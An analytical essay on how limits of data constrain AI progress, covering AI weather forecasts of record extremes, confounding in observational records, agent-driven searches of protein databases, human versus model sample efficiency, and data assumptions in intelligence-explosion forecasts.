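L is the number of places and Y is the number of years. An expected total of ten cases requires 500 location-years, for example one place observed for 500 years or 100 places for five. Because the actual number varies by chance, 500 location-years give only a 54 per cent probability of seeing at least ten cases. Raising that probability to 95 per cent requires about 785 location-years.

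This works well for galaxies, since a supernova in one has no effect on another. Two weather stations count as independent only if an extreme at one doesn't make an extreme at the other more likely in the same year. Stations 50 km apart aren't independent, because one heatwave usually covers both. Climate patterns such as El Niño can link even distant places.

If every pair of stations has the same correlation ρ, then L stations are worth only

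L_eff = L/(1 + (L − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For 100 stations, this gives:

| Correlation between stations | Independent stations | Years needed for 500 location-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 104 |
| 1 | 1 | 500 |

With a correlation of 0.2, even a million stations provide only as much information as five independent ones. They would still record many extremes, but those extremes would cluster in a few heatwaves. This makes some large counts misleading. Zhang and colleagues, who carried out the largest test of AI forecasts on record-breaking weather, found 162,751 heat records over land in 2020 alone. They counted each grid point separately, so one large heatwave could produce thousands of records.

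Places also have to be similar enough for a model to learn about one from data on another. This conflicts with the need for independence, because nearby places are similar but share their weather, while a desert and a distant rainforest are nearly independent but have little in common.

### Forecasting weather that the record does not contain

In Zhang's test, three AI models mostly did better than the European Centre's best single forecast over all days, but the European Centre's forecast did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by more. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI has difficulty extrapolating beyond its training data.

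*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that the test doesn't justify that conclusion. The three models each give a single forecast instead of a range. A model trained to minimise squared error, for example, learns to predict the average of all the outcomes still possible. Even a perfect forecast of this kind is too low on days with record heat. A model trained on absolute error, another common choice, learns to predict the median outcome instead, with much the same effect.

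Suppose that, given everything anyone can know today, the temperature in three days will be 38 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The record is broken in 16 per cent of such cases, and the temperature in those cases averages 41 °C, so the best forecast of the average, 38 °C, looks 3 degrees too low. In cases above 42 °C, it looks 4.7 degrees too low on average. The error therefore grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even when the model hasn't failed to extrapolate. A single run of a physics-based model doesn't have this problem, because it follows one possible future instead of the average.

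A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts meant to cover the range of possible weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For Google's WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9 to 17 per cent.

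After a standard statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble missed only 9 to 16 per cent of the records, partly because it predicted records too often. On a score that also penalises false alarms, the corrected ensemble was 14 per cent better than the uncorrected one for forecasts three days ahead, and WeatherNext 2 was 24 per cent better.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles and also found them ahead on heat and cold records at almost every lead time from two to ten days. For wind, the advantage shrank as the records became more extreme. Wessel's group found that the physics-based ensemble predicted heat records too rarely, while Van Velthoven's found that it predicted the most extreme ones too often. The two groups used different reconstructions of past weather, and Van Velthoven's group showed that this choice alone can reverse a ranking.

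Both studies cover a single year, so they probably contain far fewer independent heatwaves than their large samples suggest. Van Velthoven's grid points are about 170 km apart near the equator, which smooths out local extremes. Testing forecasts of rare events also requires that such events have occurred, and more compute won't produce more of them.

Extreme weather can also set a record for one region or for the whole world. In 2024 Dubai had roughly twice the highest rainfall for its region in the training data, yet GraphCast and another AI model predicted the event up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues, cited by Messori and colleagues, attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the data. Sun's group had earlier trained a network on data without any strong tropical cyclones, and it predicted storms of Category 5, the highest class, poorly. The test covered only one fairly old model,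 but it is informative because the researchers knew exactly what the training data lacked.

A cold front that crossed the American High Plains in December 2022 is harder to classify. Temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's arrival better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models predicted far too gentle a drop in temperature. The researchers speculate that the AI models had learned how fast such fronts usually travel.

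AI can therefore forecast weather that is new to one place if something similar has happened elsewhere. Its ability to forecast weather that is new to the whole planet is much less certain. Physics-based models may remain useful there, since their equations still apply when weather breaks historical records. Combining the two can work better than using either alone. During floods in North China in 2023, a regional physics-based model gave useful warnings of extreme rain 8.5 days ahead when researchers fed it an AI forecast of the surrounding weather, but only 3 days ahead when they fed it a physics-based forecast.

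### Why more records do not remove confounding

Unlike a forecaster, who only has to predict what will happen, a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen if the patient took it. Records of events that nobody controlled can give a precise but wrong answer to that question.

Suppose a pill has no effect at all, but health-conscious people are more likely to take it. They make up 80 per cent of the people who take the pill and 40 per cent of those who don't. Within ten years, 5 per cent of health-conscious people and 15 per cent of the others have a heart attack. The rates in the two groups are:

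- with the pill: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 per cent
- without the pill: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 11 per cent

The pill seems to prevent four heart attacks per 100 people. This is confounding, in which a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. With n people in each group, the expected squared error of the estimate is

squared error = bias² + variance/n

The bias here is 4 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, chance adds a typical error of 1.3 points. With 100,000 in each group, it adds only 0.13 points, but the total error is still about 4 points. The larger study is hardly more accurate, yet its false result looks much more certain.

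Doctors made a similar mistake with hormone therapy after menopause. For years, large studies found less heart disease among women who took it. In 2002 a trial that assigned women at random found that a common combination of hormones slightly raised the risk. The women in the earlier studies who chose the therapy tended to be healthier and richer to begin with.

Suppose health-conscious people are more likely to take a pill that doesn't prevent heart attacks. A model trained on 100 million medical histories could correctly predict that people who take the pill have fewer heart attacks, but recommending it would still be wrong. If the records show who is health-conscious, the model can compare people who are equally health-conscious, and the false benefit disappears. A model can't adjust for a factor that nobody recorded, so better instruments can reduce bias that adding more patients would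 not remove.

Some events assign people to groups at random, as an experimenter would. During the Vietnam War, the United States drew birth dates at random to decide which men to draft, so economists could later use tax records to estimate how military service affected earnings. More computing power might help AI find other natural experiments like this in old archives, but only ones that have already happened.

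### Old records of a changing world

Old records also lose value when the thing they describe changes. Suppose the average summer temperature at some place varies by 1 °C from year to year and rises by 0.05 °C a year. A forecaster who estimates the present climate by averaging the last k summers uses data that are about k/2 years old, so the squared error is roughly

(0.05 × k/2)² + 1²/k

The first term is the bias from old data, and the second is the variance. The best k is about nine, which gives a typical error of 0.4 °C. Averaging 40 summers gives an error of 1.0 °C, about the same as using last summer alone.

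A model that includes the warming trend can use all 40 summers, as long as the trend continues in the same way. Extremes make this harder. In a stable climate, the chance that a new year beats a 43-year record is 1 in 44. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that hot records over land now fall several times more often than they would in a stable climate. Compute can produce simulations of a warmer climate, and training AI models on them may help, but Messori and colleagues say this is still largely untested for forecasting unprecedented weather.

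Human behaviour can change faster than the climate. Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the spread of flu. In early 2013, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was about twice the official figure. Changes to Google's search engine and heavy news coverage probably changed what people searched for. Economic forecasts can also change economic patterns, because companies and governments act on them.

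### Searching old DNA with new computing power

Researchers can still use compute to find things in records that nobody has examined closely. Biologists collect DNA from soil, seawater and other places and store the sequences in public databases, mostly without knowing what the genes do. Programs usually search these databases for features chosen in advance, so they miss unusual patterns that an expert might notice. Yoon and colleagues at Anthropic argue that too few experts have time to look for them.

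In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. They were looking for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how one agent carried out each task and another checked the work. In 21.5 hours, the agents scored 3,564 candidates and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

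One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria, next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists then found that the virus copies the repeats into separate short RNA molecules. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does, and the team hadn't shown that the enzyme is active.

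Who found it first is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). His team came across the enzymes in 2022 and shared unpublished material with Claude while using it for code and drafts. Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying but suspects that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggests. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them.

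Outsiders can't settle this dispute yet because the Copenhagen work is unpublished. On either account, the stored sequences contained a pattern that nobody had described in print, so the dispute has limited bearing on the question of unused data. But if several laboratories already knew of the pattern, as one American bioengineer said, the agents mainly saved time rather than finding something people would have missed.

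The agents used 215.6 million tokens, or about one for every nine protein groups, so conventional programs must have done most of the sorting. If reading a typical protein takes 300 tokens, reading one from every group would take 570 billion, about 2,600 times as many as the search used. Agents have therefore never read much of the database directly, though most of it may not be worth reading.

Earlier searches, done without language-model agents, also found new things in old sequences. Live Science's *188 new types of CRISPR revealed by algorithm* describes a search that led to laboratory tests of four systems, two of which made precise cuts in the DNA of human cells. The Innovative Genomics Institute describes a search for Cas13, a CRISPR enzyme whose sequence varies so much between species that ordinary searches miss related versions. Those versions are more alike in shape, so a search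 that compares predicted structures can find them. In such cases a better method made old data usable, which more computing power with the old method might not have done.

Poor access can also keep existing data from being used. Luebbert and colleagues asked several AI agents to fetch virus sequences from a public database. Even the best models weren't reliable enough until the team gave them a dedicated retrieval program, which raised accuracy to nearly 100 per cent.

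The compute elasticity of new observations is probably close to zero, which matches the initial guess. It can be well above zero for existing records while they still contain patterns that nobody has used.

### How to measure what is still unused

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same method could work for discoveries. If two independent searches of one database find a and b real systems, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

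N = a × b/m

If one search finds 20 systems, another finds 30, and five systems appear in both, the estimated total is 120. The two searches have found 45 of them, leaving 75 still to be found. If 15 systems appear in both, the estimated total is 40 and only five are left. The true total is probably higher than the estimate, since both searches tend to find the most obvious systems.

The searches would have to be independent, which is what the Copenhagen dispute is about. Laboratories would also have to confirm what each system does, because a long list of odd patterns with unknown functions is poor evidence of how much useful knowledge the data contain. Repeating the search on an unchanged database with ten and a hundred times the compute would show whether the number of confirmed discoveries keeps rising or soon levels off.

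For weather, researchers could train the same kind of model on 10, 20 and 40 years of data and compare the forecasts for later years. If going from 20 to 40 years still improves the forecasts a lot, elapsed time is an important limit. Researchers could also train newer and older kinds of models on the same 40 years. If each new generation forecasts better, the older models did not use all the information in the record.

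There is already a hint of this in the comparison by Wessel and colleagues. WeatherNext 2 beat the physics-based ensemble's three-day temperature forecasts by 25 per cent, while a system based on the older GenCast beat them by 17 per cent. Both learned mainly from the same few decades of weather, although WeatherNext 2 may also have learned from a few later years.

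## How much real-world data a better learner would need

A shortage of data matters less if a learner needs few examples. Davidson expects automated AI research to produce AI that can learn a job from about as much experience as a human trainee gets. Reed doubts that better learning can make up for experience that nobody has recorded. Who is right depends on how much more data current AI needs than people do to learn the same task, and on how much experience companies could collect from ordinary jobs.

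### The words people hear and the tokens models read

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The data black hole at the center of AI* (originally "The sample efficiency black hole"). He argues that AI has improved mainly through more and better data, and that it may not learn much more from each example than it did a few years ago.

Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which Patel calls "close to a million fold difference".

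The estimate of human intake holds up. Sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years is about 105,000 hours, which at 2,000 words an hour gives 210 million words, or 280 million tokens. The millionfold ratio is probably too high, because it would require a model trained on 280 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion, about 130,000 times as many as a person takes in. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives a smaller gap, with models training on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as children encounter by age 13 (fewer than 100 million), but that range fits older models better than current ones.

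### How much a larger model would help

The brain may need fewer examples partly because it is so large. It has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. Larger models need less text to reach a given loss, but Patel calculates that even an infinitely large one would still need about a tenth as much.

The Chinchilla law confirms this. An unlimited model has no model penalty, so its data penalty can be larger without raising the total loss. If the original model and dataset were the best size for their compute, the unlimited model needs less data by a factor of

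(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is about 7 with the refitted constants and 8.5 with the original ones. In the earlier example with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, a model of unlimited size would reach the same loss with 2.2 trillion tokens, which is still about 7,800 times what a person takes in. Repeating text and other ways of stretching a corpus might save another factor of ten, but that would not close the gap.

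This calculation is about loss, which may be the wrong measure. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), even small language models such as GPT-2 seem to predict the next token better than people do, yet they are far worse at most useful tasks. People therefore learn useful skills from few tokens without reaching a low loss, and the scaling law doesn't show how many tokens a model would need to learn those skills.

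### Evolution and childhood as earlier training

People often reply to Patel that a newborn benefits from billions of years of evolution, while a new network starts with random parameters. Patel answers that the human genome, at 3 gigabytes, is too small to store anything like a trained model. The genome is actually only 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters has four possible values and so takes up two bits. A model with 5 trillion parameters at one byte each is more than 6,000 times as large as the genome.

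Patel concludes that evolution mostly supplied a good way of learning rather than knowledge. If so, that is encouraging for Davidson, because a learning method that fits in the genome must be fairly compact, although evolution took a very long time to find it.

People also inherit knowledge from society. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, a Hacker News discussion started by crescit_eundo, one reader points out that students learn mathematics quickly because generations of mathematicians have already put it into a convenient form, and that a caveman with the same brain would find it much harder. But models read the same textbooks and still need far more text than students do.

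Childhood experience is a better explanation for part of the gap. A teenager who learns to drive already knows how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do. Dubey and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps in 2018 by changing a simple video game so that people could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and enemies. The time people needed to finish the game rose from under 2 minutes to over 20.

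How much data a child gets from the senses depends heavily on how one counts. From measurements on guinea pigs, Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. The two eyes see much the same things, so together they might send 12 million. Over the 200 million seconds a child is awake before age 12, that comes to 2.4 × 10^15 bits, about 17 times the information in Qwen3's training text if each token carries 4 bits. Patel's estimate for all the senses is tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, at most a hundredth of Qwen3's total.

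The lower estimate is probably more relevant, because visual data are so repetitive. Patel and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* both add that blind and deaf people get much less sensory data but are no less intelligent. So although childhood experience explains why people learn to drive quickly, raw sensory data probably don't explain their general ability to learn.

### Using compute to get more from each experience

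People can also imagine how a past experience would have gone if they had acted differently. Some AI systems do something similar by learning a model of a game from a little real play, then using it to plan or practise.

EfficientZero V2 (Wang et al., 2024) beat the human score in 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of about two hours of play. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100 points, while the human player scored almost 70,000. Dreamer 4, a 2025 successor to the Dreamer algorithm, learned to find diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recordings, without playing the real game during training.

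These results suggest that part of the gap exists because developers have had plenty of text and little reason to use less of it, and that closing the gap would take more compute for each real example. Nobody has yet built such a model of the world broad enough for an AI to practise office work or medicine in.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

Another objection, from the Hacker News reader, is that Patel compares a person's lifetime with the wrong phase of a model's training. The reader thinks the fairer comparison is with in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Models can learn a new programming language this way from a few examples.

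People did better in the first tests of this kind. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) found that people improved faster and more steadily than models on tasks that required reasoning.

More recent models come close to the best human players. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 text games with hidden and often absurd rules, so that models can't rely on what they have read. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion, but hard work doesn't. Players had five or ten attempts at each game and could use what they had learned from earlier attempts.

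| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Five best people | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 6.3 |

The best person improved faster than any model and reached a higher peak, but Claude had the best average. Li and colleagues chose the top people by their peak scores, which makes the human results look better than those of a typical player.

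ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games without instructions, shows a similar change. Leading systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026, although people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally needs about as many actions as a person, counting only the levels the model completed. The person in this comparison is the median player from a panel of about ten members of the public, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

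In short games, then, the gap in sample efficiency is far smaller than a hundred thousandfold. But a job lasts much longer than a game, and a trainee who works for two years, or about 3,600 hours, and takes in 2,000 words an hour would take in nearly 10 million tokens, not counting images. A model would have to keep all of this in its prompt or summarise it. Li and colleagues found that complete records often worked better than summaries, because a summary can turn an early mistake into a fixed rule. In-context learning may therefore get worse as the experience gets longer.

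### The learner driver and other new skills

Patel argues that even if pretraining only gives a model what people get from evolution and childhood, each new skill should be easy to add afterwards, but it isn't. AI developers hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill, and the model may attempt every practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors.

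This shows what developers spend, not the minimum that a model needs. They want a skill to work reliably for millions of users, and the cost per user is tiny. Patel accepts that this makes inefficient training worthwhile for common tasks. Some new skills also need little data. For example, Generalist's robot model learned short tasks from five minutes of data each.

Patel's main example is driving, which a teenager can learn with about 20 hours of practice. Patel says that even if the teenager's first 16 years count as preparation, the total is at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

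A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Waymo's cars have driven roughly 200 million miles without a driver, or 10 million hours at an average of 20 miles an hour. That is about 100 times the teenager's total, or only two orders of magnitude more. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance system. At 40 miles an hour, that is 250 million hours, or 2,700 times the teenager's total, which fits Patel's claim.

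Mileage is a poor measure of how much data the cars needed, though. Waymo drove many of those miles after its cars already worked, and it also trains them on billions of simulated miles. The cars must drive better than a teenager after 20 lessons before a company can put thousands of them on the road. The model also has to run on a computer inside the car, which limits its size. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters, and smaller models need more data to perform as well as larger ones.

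These points probably explain much, but not all, of the gap in driving. No existing system could spend the equivalent of 16 years on videos and computer games and then learn to drive in 20 hours, even on a much larger computer.

### Has training become more sample efficient?

Most measurements of progress in training methods are of how efficiently they use compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined an estimate that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using small training runs, the paper could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from methods that help more as compute grows.

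*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, guesses that better learning algorithms have increased training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the switch to the Transformer. It attributes much of the other progress to better data. A tenfold reduction in compute cuts the data needed only about threefold if developers split it between smaller models and fewer tokens, as the Chinchilla law advises. Davidson also says in the Forethought essay that it is unclear how much sample efficiency has improved.

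The annual BabyLM contest directly tests how well models learn from limited text. In its smallest English category, models train on at most 10 million words, about what a child encounters in 16 months, and may see each word ten times on average. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that an AI system researched and developed itself. It averaged 42.25 across nine measures, compared with 41.80 for the best entry from another team. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, the leading entries scored between 36 and 41, while random guessing would score 37.5.

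AI can therefore already do research on sample efficiency, as Davidson's argument requires, but this gain was small. The strict limit on repeating text also rules out methods that use a lot of compute on little text. In Slowrun, a benchmark that allows many passes over a small fixed text, one combination of methods made the text as useful as almost 13 times as much text. Sample efficiency is clearly improving where researchers work on it, but these gains are tiny compared with the hundred-thousandfold gap in Patel's comparison.

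### What 1,000 people could record in four months

Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have 300 years of experience of that job within four months. The figure is right if it counts working years, since 1,000 people working for a third of a year make 333 years. At 1,800 working hours a year, each person would record 600 hours, for a total of 600,000 hours for each job. That is only 68 years of continuous video, but it is more than Generalist reported collecting for all its robot models by April 2026.

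If a trainee needs two years to learn the job, the recordings contain about 170 times as much experience as one trainee gets. A learner could therefore need up to 170 times as much experience as a person and still have enough data, provided that further recordings keep adding something new. Current models might already be this efficient for some jobs if in-context learning is the right comparison, but they would fall far short if Patel's ratio applied to new skills.

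Recording 1,000 kinds of job would take a million people and 600 million hours. Paying these people an extra $10 an hour would cost $6 billion, about a third of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, so money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. But many skills are specific to one role in one company. Davidson expects AI to learn these by following the one person who does the job, as an apprentice would, which takes longer.

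### What the recordings would leave out

A camera shows what a worker did but not why, or what would have happened if the worker had done something else. Workers could explain their decisions aloud, though experts often can't say how they know something. Even explained demonstrations are harder for AI to learn from than for people. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) tested an AI system and a person on the same questions after they had watched the same videos. Both improved with more videos, but the person often needed only one good video, and the AI system remained less accurate. The human comparison was too small to estimate the gap reliably.

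A trainee also makes mistakes and gets corrected. Recordings of skilled workers contain few beginner's mistakes, so an AI trained on them might not know how to recover from its own. It would need supervised practice after watching, and how long that takes depends on how quickly feedback arrives in that job.

The recordings would also miss some rare events. Something that happens to each worker once in ten years should appear about 33 times, but something that happens once in 1,000 years has only a 28 per cent chance of appearing at all. Recording more workers would help with rare events, but not with seasonal ones that fall outside the recording period. If the recording runs from July to October, it won't show how to close the books in December, no matter how many accountants it includes.

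Delayed results are the hardest to capture. Suppose workers make decisions at a steady rate during a recording of length T, and each result takes time d to arrive. The share of decisions whose results appear in the recording is 1 − d/T, or zero if d is longer than T. For a four-month recording:

| Time until the result | Example | Share of results recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Repairing a machine | 94% |
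| 1 month | Running an advertisement | 75% |
| 3 months | Changing a supplier | 25% |
| 2 years | Hiring a manager | 0% |

Old company records can partly fill this gap, since they show which managers did well and which loans people repaid. But they rarely contain everything the decision-maker knew at the time. Four months may therefore be enough to learn to repair machines or handle routine office work, but not to make good long-term decisions, which human trainees can't learn in four months either.

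### Why firms may keep their data

Davidson is more confident that people could make the recordings than that companies would share them. Many companies already buy AI services only from developers who promise never to train on their data. Even a very high price, perhaps paid in the AI developer's shares, might not persuade them. Chief executives may want to keep running their businesses, or may overvalue their data.

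Davidson is more optimistic about exclusive arrangements, where each company gets its own copy of the AI, trained on its data. The company keeps its advantage, although that advantage depends partly on an AI instead of its employees. According to a footnote in the Forethought essay, legal barriers might also be manageable, because companies already share sensitive data with cloud providers and the training could take place on the company's own systems. But employees may resist recording their work to train an AI that would replace them, and companies may not trust the developer to keep their data separate.

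Exclusive arrangements solve part of the problem of trust, but they also reduce the data available to each copy, which makes sample efficiency much more important. If the 1,000 workers belong to 20 companies with 50 workers each, one company's recordings contain only 17 years of experience after four months. This is about eight times what a trainee gets, so the learner could be at most eight times less efficient than a person, compared with 170 times if it had all the workers' recordings. A company that needed the full 333 years would have to record its own workers for almost seven years.

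Davidson replies that once one company in a competitive industry uses AI, its rivals will have to do the same before long. This is plausible for call centres or software companies, but less so where one firm has most of the expertise, as in advanced chipmaking, or where the employer is a government.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

Researchers could give people and models the same new jobs to learn. Each job should depend on software, rules or equipment made for the experiment, so that nothing about it appears in the models' training data. One group of learners would only watch recordings. Another would also practise under a supervisor, and the researchers would count every correction. They would measure how many hours of experience each learner needs to do the job as well as a competent employee.

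The test should include models from several years and let them learn both in the prompt and through further training. It should also include physical work and at least one job in which results take months to arrive. If the best models needed less than eight times as much experience as people, a medium-sized company could train an AI on its own recordings. If they needed between eight and 170 times as much, companies would have to pool their data. If they needed more than that, Davidson's four months would be too short even if everyone cooperated.

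A second experiment could test whether today's models are being trained the wrong way. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* suggests training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, with unusually large adjustments at each step. The theory is unlikely by the paper's own estimate, but the test is feasible. If such a model learned general skills from a few hundred million words, the Chinchilla calculation would be a poor guide to how much data AI needs.

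## How forecasts of AI progress account for data

A forecaster can leave data out of the model, count better data as if it were extra compute, or treat the supply of data as a limit. The choice matters most for predictions of a software intelligence explosion. These predictions extrapolate past efficiency gains, and some of those gains may have come from human sources of data that will run out.

### Trend lines, limits and effective compute

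The simplest forecasts extend a past trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's figures on its own research. If the trend holds, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The calculation doesn't include data, but Anthropic kept getting new data throughout the period it covers, so extending the trend assumes that equally useful data will keep arriving.

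Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, considers several reasons why training compute might stop growing, including a shortage of data, and finds none strong enough to predict an end to the trend. Epoch AI expects public human text to last until at least 2027 and synthetic data to help after that. It finds a data bottleneck hard to rule out but thinks it can probably be overcome.

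On that trend, the largest training runs would each use about 10^29 operations by 2030. If a run used all of them for pretraining, at 20 tokens per parameter, it would need √(20 × 10^29/6), or about 580 trillion tokens. That is nearly twice the estimated stock of usable human text. The forecast therefore holds only if generated data makes up the difference or developers use much of the compute for something other than pretraining.

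Many other forecasts combine everything that makes training more efficient into one number. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter explains the usual definition:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If a new method trains an equally capable model with 10^25 operations instead of 3 × 10^25, efficiency has tripled. The gain is the same whether the saving came from a better network or cleaner text. Forethought's model of an intelligence explosion starts from efficiency gains measured this way, so it includes the effect of better data but doesn't show how large it is.

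### How much of the gain is better data

Published estimates of software progress range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error bars. The essay's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Almost six years passed between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, so tenfold a year would make the later model's training about a million times as efficient. The two networks' designs seem far too similar to explain a gain that large.

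One possible explanation is that some methods help more as training runs grow. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16.

The other is better data, including text from stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute. This is a 33-fold gain only if the compute that went into the larger model is left out.

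Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of data and training methods. They trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. For models trained with 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved results by the same amount as multiplying compute by 12, while switching recipes was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7.

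At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size uses about 5.8 billion tokens. The 2019 collection already had about 9 billion, so the gain probably came from better text, not more text. By 2025, developers were filtering web pages with programs trained to predict which text improves a model.

The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them is reasonable. The product is a factor of 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year, and on a logarithmic scale about two-thirds of it comes from data. This yearly rate is far below the essay's best guess of ten. If that guess is right, most software progress happened in areas the experiment didn't cover, such as reinforcement learning or much larger runs.

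Patel and Han also suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb poor text along with good. They think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't appear in small runs. The two-thirds figure is therefore at best a rough guide to the largest models.

### What changes if the human sources run out

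Forethought's model depends on the returns to research, r:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

The inputs to research are researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments. The ratio r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of the inputs. If inputs and efficiency both triple every year, r is 1, the threshold for an intelligence explosion.

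The table assumes that inputs triple every year and that two-thirds of past software progress came from better data, as in Patel and Han's experiment. It gives the value of r for three possible futures:

| Past software progress | Data gains continue | Data gains half as large | Data gains stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10× a year | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.70 |

With the slower estimate, r starts at the threshold of 1, so any loss of gains from data pushes it below the threshold. With the faster estimate, an explosion is still possible if gains from data halve, but not if they stop. By one estimate, limited compute for experiments divides r by three, which would bring every value in the table under 1.

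The last column is probably too pessimistic. Researchers who now work on data could work on algorithms instead, and some better data don't come from people, such as games that a chess program plays against itself.

Forethought accepts that its forecasts are too aggressive if data become much harder to improve above human level. But Davidson argues that losing human sources makes every later step harder by about the same factor, which in the model delays an explosion without changing r. The table instead assumes a permanent drop in returns. We can't tell from past progress which assumption is right, because nearly all of it happened below human level, except in games and a few similar fields.

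Scale-dependent methods raise a similar problem. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates it with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the second model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the new methods with only 10^25 operations, the old methods might need just 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, which would make the new methods 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

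The second figure is the right one for an explosion on fixed hardware, and using it lowers r by about a quarter. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. A company could correct for data in the same way, by training its new methods on last year's data.

### An economic model of research

A bakery with ten times as many bakers but the same oven doesn't make ten times as much bread. Economists have a standard formula for inputs that depend on each other like this. With labour L and data D, both starting at 1 and equally important, output is

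Y = (L^ρ/2 + D^ρ/2)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is −1 and AI raises L to 100 while D stays at 1, then

Y = 1/(0.005 + 0.5) ≈ 1.98

Even unlimited labour would raise output Y only to 2. The formula is the same as the waiting-time formula for a research cycle that is half waiting. If ρ is close to 0, the inputs can replace each other more easily, and the same hundredfold increase in labour raises output tenfold.

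The formula may not fit AI research well. Nobody has measured ρ in AI research after a hundredfold increase in labour, and a value that fits small changes may be wrong for such a large one. Data also aren't much like ovens, since researchers can share the same data.

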